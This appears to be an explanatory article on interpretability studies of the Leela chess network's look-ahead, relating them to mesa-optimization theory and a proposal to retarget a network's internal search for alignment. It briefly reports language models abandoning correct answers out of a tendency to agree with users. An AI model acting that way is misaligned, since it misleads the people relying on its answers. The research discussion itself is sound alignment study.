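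They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until two plies later.

The experiment used *activation patching*. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that altered the best move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions, copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original, and let that run continue. If the correct move then became much less likely, that square had held information the network needed.

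Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) in one of the later layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

Other tests supported the same conclusion. One attention head often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Removing that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, far more than removing all 4,095 other connections in the head. A simple classifier could also predict the third move's target square from the activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained network.

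As of 2024, Jenner and colleagues had good evidence that future moves influence a chess network's choice of its present move in difficult tactical positions. That evidence covered only a single line of play, and they had not tested whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line. The effects weakened with distance, and the seventh move seemed to be near the limit. Cruz also studied 609 positions with two about equally good lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. A network that compares alternatives would be expected to behave this way, but Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or doing sophisticated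 pattern matching.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network and again found signs of look-ahead. They broke its activations down into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a chess idea, and identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the two moves it rated highest. On average, the two sets shared roughly 13 features, or 7 percent of the features in both sets combined. The network therefore seems to work out its candidate moves largely in parallel, and may compare them only at the end, when it scores every move.

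The most important revision came from Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They applied the network's final step, which turns activations into move probabilities, to earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen at each stage. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they called "forgotten", the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but was later replaced by another, usually a quiet one. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected by almost the same criteria. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, so the look-ahead was working and something later overrode it.

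The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, since 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice. To test this, they added a fixed set of numbers to the activations near the end of the network, chosen to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

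This shows that a preference for safety can affect the choice, but it's weaker evidence that the preference caused the override. With the same change, the network solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change may simply have made the network more likely to sacrifice, which helps in puzzles whether or not the network has already found the answer.

### Is Leela's network an optimizer?

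*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly by an objective represented explicitly inside the system. The paper calls the training procedure the *base optimizer*. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

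A classical chess program is clearly an optimizer, because its code contains both a search and an objective. Leela's network meets at most part of the definition. It represents and uses future moves, and it seems to handle more than one line, but none of the experiments found an explicit objective for scoring those lines. The network might instead have learned many separate connections, each making a move more likely when a certain continuation is present.

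*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes a system that has been optimized for something from one that is itself optimizing for something. Training optimized Leela's network to predict which moves a search would favour, and a large enough collection of rules of thumb might do that well. Good play therefore doesn't show whether the network is itself optimizing for anything.

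The forgotten puzzles show how a network's behaviour can depart from its training objective. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these puzzles, and it gave 93 percent of its weight to the correct move on average. The training objective would therefore have rewarded the sacrifice. The network had probably not been trained on these positions, and it applied a preference that works in most others. This mismatch doesn't require a second objective inside the network.

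### Retargeting the search

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to redirect a network's internal search, if it has one. Researchers would locate the search, find the network's own concept for the result they want, and make that concept the search's target. The network would then pursue the new target with the same skill. In a classical program this corresponds to editing the payoffs, and the chess results bear on several of the proposal's assumptions.

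For the lesson to carry over, a learned system must contain a search. Leela partly meets this condition, since it looks ahead in tactical positions, though perhaps not with a single procedure. Cruz found that different attention heads mattered in different kinds of position. The head that passes information back from later moves was especially important when the line ended in checkmate, and another head was more active when the line ended without it.

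That finding also counts against a clean separation between the search and its goal, which is what the proposal needs most. If some of the machinery is specific to giving checkmate, nobody can simply redirect it to another goal. Lin and colleagues did find features that are active when the network rates a position as nearly won or nearly lost. These features could just as well reflect the network's evaluation as serve as its objective, and nobody has shown that the look-ahead uses them to choose between lines.

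The search must also control what the network does. It often has a large influence, but later layers overrode it in thousands of puzzles. A retargeted search might find a way to lose, but the final layers might then replace it with a solid move.

The evidence is more favourable on whether the network has suitable concepts. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features in Maia-3 for forks, pins and many other ideas, located on the squares involved. Lin and colleagues found a feature in Leela for squares where the enemy queen threatens checkmate, which could be useful for changing the program's goal to losing. When that feature was active, their rule for such a threat held 67 percent of the time, but the feature was active in only 10 percent of the cases that fitted the rule. Other features may cover the rest, so a researcher would have to find them all.

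Finally, the search has to examine the right lines for the new target. Leela learned from games in which both sides tried to win, so its search probably favors the replies of an opponent who wants to win. A player trying to lose against an opponent who resists needs to consider quite different replies, as the selfmate problems showed, and changing the target would not teach Leela which ones to examine.

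None of these experiments tried to give Leela a new objective. The steering by Sandmann and colleagues comes closest, but it only made the network less cautious, and the network still played to win. The steering resembles the patch that made CPW-Engine attack more, not a change to the payoffs. A direct test would use positions where White can force a selfmate in two or three moves. Researchers would alter the network's activations, count how often it found the solution, and compare that count with the result for the same network after some training on selfmates.

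### How far chess is a guide

Leela's training may never have favored keeping its objective separate from the rest of its computation. It played one game with one set of payoffs, so a network that built the aim into every part of its computation would play no worse. A system trained on many tasks has to respond to a different aim each time, and might develop a search that takes the aim as an input. Maia-3 learned to respond to different ratings because its training varied them. Retargeting could therefore work in a more general system even if it failed completely in Leela, which seems the best reason not to treat the chess results as a refutation of Wentworth.

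In other respects chess makes the task look too easy. Its rules are exact and engines can identify the correct move, so Jenner and colleagues could collect thousands of positions with a single winning line and check whether the network represented it. Few real tasks allow such a test. The goal of chess is also known, and people can state a new one in a few words, whereas they may struggle to say exactly what they want a system to do in other settings. Jenner and colleagues add that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and that they can't draw immediate conclusions about language models from their results.

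The finding most likely to carry over is that we cannot predict what a network will do just by locating an algorithm in it. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar cases in language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but is later overridden by a false example in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. Anyone who retargeted a search in such a system would have to test the whole system's behaviour as well as the part they changed.

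A chess network could provide a fairer test of the proposal if its developers trained it on many variants and gave it the payoffs as an input. Researchers could then look for where the network stores those payoffs, edit them there, and check whether the network plays the same moves as it does when they change the input instead.
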